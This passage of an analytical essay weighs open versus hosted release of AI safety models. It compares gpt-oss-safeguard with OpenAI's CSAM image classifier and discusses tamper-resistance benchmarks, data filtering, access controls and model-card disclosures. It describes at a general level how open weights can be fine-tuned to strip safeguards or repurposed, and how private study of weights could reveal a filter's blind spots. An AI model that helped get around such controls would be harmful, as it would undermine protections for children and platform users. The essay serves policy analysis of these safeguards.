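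This is probably the best result so far, but it covers only fairly small models and one subject. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found with a search tool. OpenAI also removed some hazardous biology material from the pretraining data for gpt-oss, but its worst-case fine-tuning study did not compare the model with an unfiltered version, so it doesn't show how much the filter helped.

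These methods have been hard to compare because each team chose its own tests. *TamperBench* (2026) tests 21 open-weight models, including some with added defences, against the same nine kinds of tampering. This should make exaggerated claims easier to spot, though a model that resists all nine could still be vulnerable to other kinds.

### Whether the same methods could block ordinary chat

All three methods depend on separating what the developer wants to keep from what it wants to block. This is feasible for knowledge of biological weapons, which a forum filter hardly needs. Conversational ability is much harder to separate, because gpt-oss-safeguard reads unfamiliar policies and explains its labels with the same abilities a chatbot uses to answer questions.

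A toy calculation illustrates the conflict. Let s, between 0 and 1, be a model's ability to follow written instructions, and k its knowledge of a dangerous subject. Suppose that labelling needs only s, so that L_keep = (1 − s)². To block the dangerous subject, the developer adds λk². The total is smallest when s = 1 and k = 0, so the model labels perfectly and knows nothing dangerous. To block chat, which also needs s, the developer has to add λs² instead. The total is then

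(1 − s)² + λs²

which is smallest at s = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the model keeps half its ability and does both jobs badly.

Chat needs some abilities that labelling doesn't, such as writing at length or keeping track of a long conversation, and a developer might be able to suppress those. But a model that still followed instructions and gave short answers would be good enough for many help desks.

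To filter the training data, the developer would also have to remove conversations, questions with answers, and much else that teaches a model how people use language, including the language a moderation model has to understand. The developer would then have to pretrain the safety model from scratch, which costs far more than fine-tuning an existing one.

Even a successful block would achieve little. Deng and colleagues measure success by whether adapting a protected model takes as many resources as training a new one. That standard is sensible if the restricted ability is hard to get elsewhere. But anyone who wants an ordinary chatbot can download gpt-oss, so making gpt-oss-safeguard hard to convert would deprive them of nothing. No one seems to have published an attempt to make a safety model resist ordinary chat, and these are good reasons not to prioritize one.

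### Gated downloads and hosted access

A developer can control access without changing the model. With a gated download, such as Meta's for Llama Guard 4, the developer can reject applicants and keep a list of those it accepted. After the download, however, it has no more control over the model than OpenAI has over gpt-oss-safeguard. Hosted access avoids this problem because the developer keeps the weights.

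On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a hosted safety model that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Many platforms compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, but that can't catch new images. The model estimates whether an uncatalogued image contains abuse, and it has a separate signal for images that may be AI-generated. Reviewers can use its risk scores to decide what to look at first.

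OpenAI offers the classifier free through its API, but organisations have to apply for access. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) says applicants need a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives such reports in the US. UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material*, which summarises an article in The Hill, adds that OpenAI won't provide the classifier to individual developers who lack training in reviewing this material.

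The requirement to review images makes sense because abuse images are a tiny share of most platforms' uploads. Suppose a classifier catches 85% of abuse images and wrongly flags one innocent image in 1,000. In a test set where half the images show abuse, more than 99% of its flags are correct. On a platform where one upload in 100,000 shows abuse, fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. It flags about 118 innocent images for each abusive one, so a platform that reported every flag automatically would accuse many innocent people.

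OpenAI's own figures are more favourable, though they come from early internal tests. According to Business Standard, OpenAI found that the classifier cut the number of images needing review by 48% while finding about as many abusive images as its existing system, and that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. These figures are consistent, because finding the same number of abusive images with 48% fewer flags makes each flagged image about 1.9 times as likely to contain abuse. UA.News describes the 48% as a fall in false flags, which would produce the same doubling only if nearly all the existing system's flags were false.

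### What the classifier's model card discloses

On the same day, OpenAI (2026) published a model card with sections on architecture, training data, tests, intended uses and known limitations, even though it kept the model's weights private. ROOST calls the card the first for a CSAM classifier.

The card also reports weaker detection for some groups of children. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. ROOST notes that OpenAI also reports weaker results for the youngest children and had not yet tested video.

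Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for revealing the gap and argue that it should investigate the causes and show improvement. They can't say whether rival classifiers do better, because the other developers publish no model cards. One of them, Camille François, works at ROOST, which connected the classifier to its free review software, Coop, so their praise is not entirely disinterested. But they emphasise results that a company would normally prefer not to advertise.

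### What OpenAI can check and withdraw

The classifier gives OpenAI several kinds of control that it doesn't have over gpt-oss-safeguard.

| | gpt-oss-safeguard | CSAM image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone who downloads it | Organisations that apply and get approval |
| What OpenAI can check beforehand | Nothing | Whether the applicant can review and report images |
| What OpenAI can observe in use | Nothing on other people's machines | Requests that reach its API |
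| What it can withdraw | Nothing that people have already downloaded | An organisation's access |
| How it can correct a fault | Publish a new version, while old copies remain in use | Change the model on its own servers |
| What outsiders can examine | The weights, and the model's behaviour on any text | The model card and, if approved, the scores |

OpenAI already uses such controls elsewhere. In *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), OpenAI says it monitors its services and tells developers when their users try to upload or generate abuse material. Developers can then ban the user, and OpenAI bans developers who fail to deal with a persistent problem. It could presumably also withdraw access from an approved organisation that misused the classifier.

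However, misuse of this classifier would be harder to recognise. On OpenAI's other services, an upload of abuse material is itself a sign of misuse. An organisation that uses the classifier properly will send such images regularly, so OpenAI would have to look for other signs, such as an unexpected volume of uploads. OpenAI also can't see through the API whether a trained person reviewed a flagged image or whether anyone reported it. Checking applicants before granting access therefore matters more here than monitoring them afterwards.

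When a classifier is hosted and an approved organisation gets only its scores, the organisation can't turn it into a chatbot, fine-tune it for another purpose, or study its weights in private to find out what it misses. Such private study would be a serious concern if offenders could download the weights.

### The case against closing access

Closing access makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims. Researchers could test gpt-oss-safeguard on policies and content they chose without asking OpenAI, and some found weaknesses, such as its collapse on long policies with exceptions. They could have run many of those tests through an API, but the developer could then have refused access, changed the model during a study or prohibited publication. Research on fine-tuning or on a model's internal states generally requires the weights.

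This objection is weaker for the CSAM classifier, because most people can't lawfully hold the images they would need to test it. OpenAI trained and evaluated it on restricted data from past cases through a partnership with NCMEC. Few outsiders could repeat the evaluation even if OpenAI published the weights. A better remedy is for an independent body with lawful access to the images to test several companies' classifiers. In its model card, OpenAI calls for shared benchmarks of this kind, and ROOST has begun research into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools.

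Gomes makes a different objection, that restrictions can push people towards services that are harder to supervise. If organisations can't get open weights and have no supervised alternative, Gomes expects them to use informal channels, depend more on foreign cloud companies, or turn to providers outside Western regulation. The paper cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. It also describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips despite American export controls.

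Both examples show that people evade restrictions on things they badly want, but they don't show what happens when a developer keeps a safety model's weights private. The employees in the survey were using public tools against their employers' rules, and few people are likely to want a content filter enough to smuggle one. An organisation that can't get a suitable filter may go without one, which would be worse for its users than any breach of OpenAI's advice.

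Some operators also have good reasons not to send content to another company. A counselling service might run gpt-oss-safeguard on its own machines to keep its clients' messages in-house. If OpenAI offered the model only through an API, the service would have to share those messages, choose another open model, or give up automated checks.

Özcan and colleagues answer the case for openness by pointing out that nobody can recall published weights and other people can repurpose them by fine-tuning. They propose tiers of release, in which a developer opens a model only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be managed. They also warn that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far isn't evidence of safety. Their proposal concerns advanced general models, but the principle that access should depend on the harm a particular model could do applies to safety models too.

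Gomes distinguishes restriction on its own from restriction with supervised alternatives, such as monitored cloud services with subsidised access, and expects the second to keep more activity where somebody can audit it. OpenAI's CSAM classifier is close to the second arrangement, because approved organisations get it free and Coop supplies the review and reporting tools that a small platform might lack. An organisation that can't meet the conditions could try other classifiers listed in OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, such as Thorn's or Google's. But ROOST describes the review and reporting requirement as normal for free tools of this kind, so those providers might refuse the organisation too.

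Gomes would prefer open weights with safeguards in the hardware, such as chips that can verify and record what large computers are running. Such chips might help authorities detect a large training run. They would do little to restrict a model to safety work, because a chip performs the same kind of calculation when gpt-oss-safeguard labels a post as when it answers a customer.

The case for closing access is strong for the CSAM classifier, because studying the weights in private could help offenders and public release would bring little extra scrutiny. The case is much weaker for gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI could host a future version, require a policy with every request and return only a label. This would stop nearly all ordinary chat, but that use is mostly harmless and OpenAI's free gpt-oss models already allow it. It would also take a private, testable filter away from services that need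 one.
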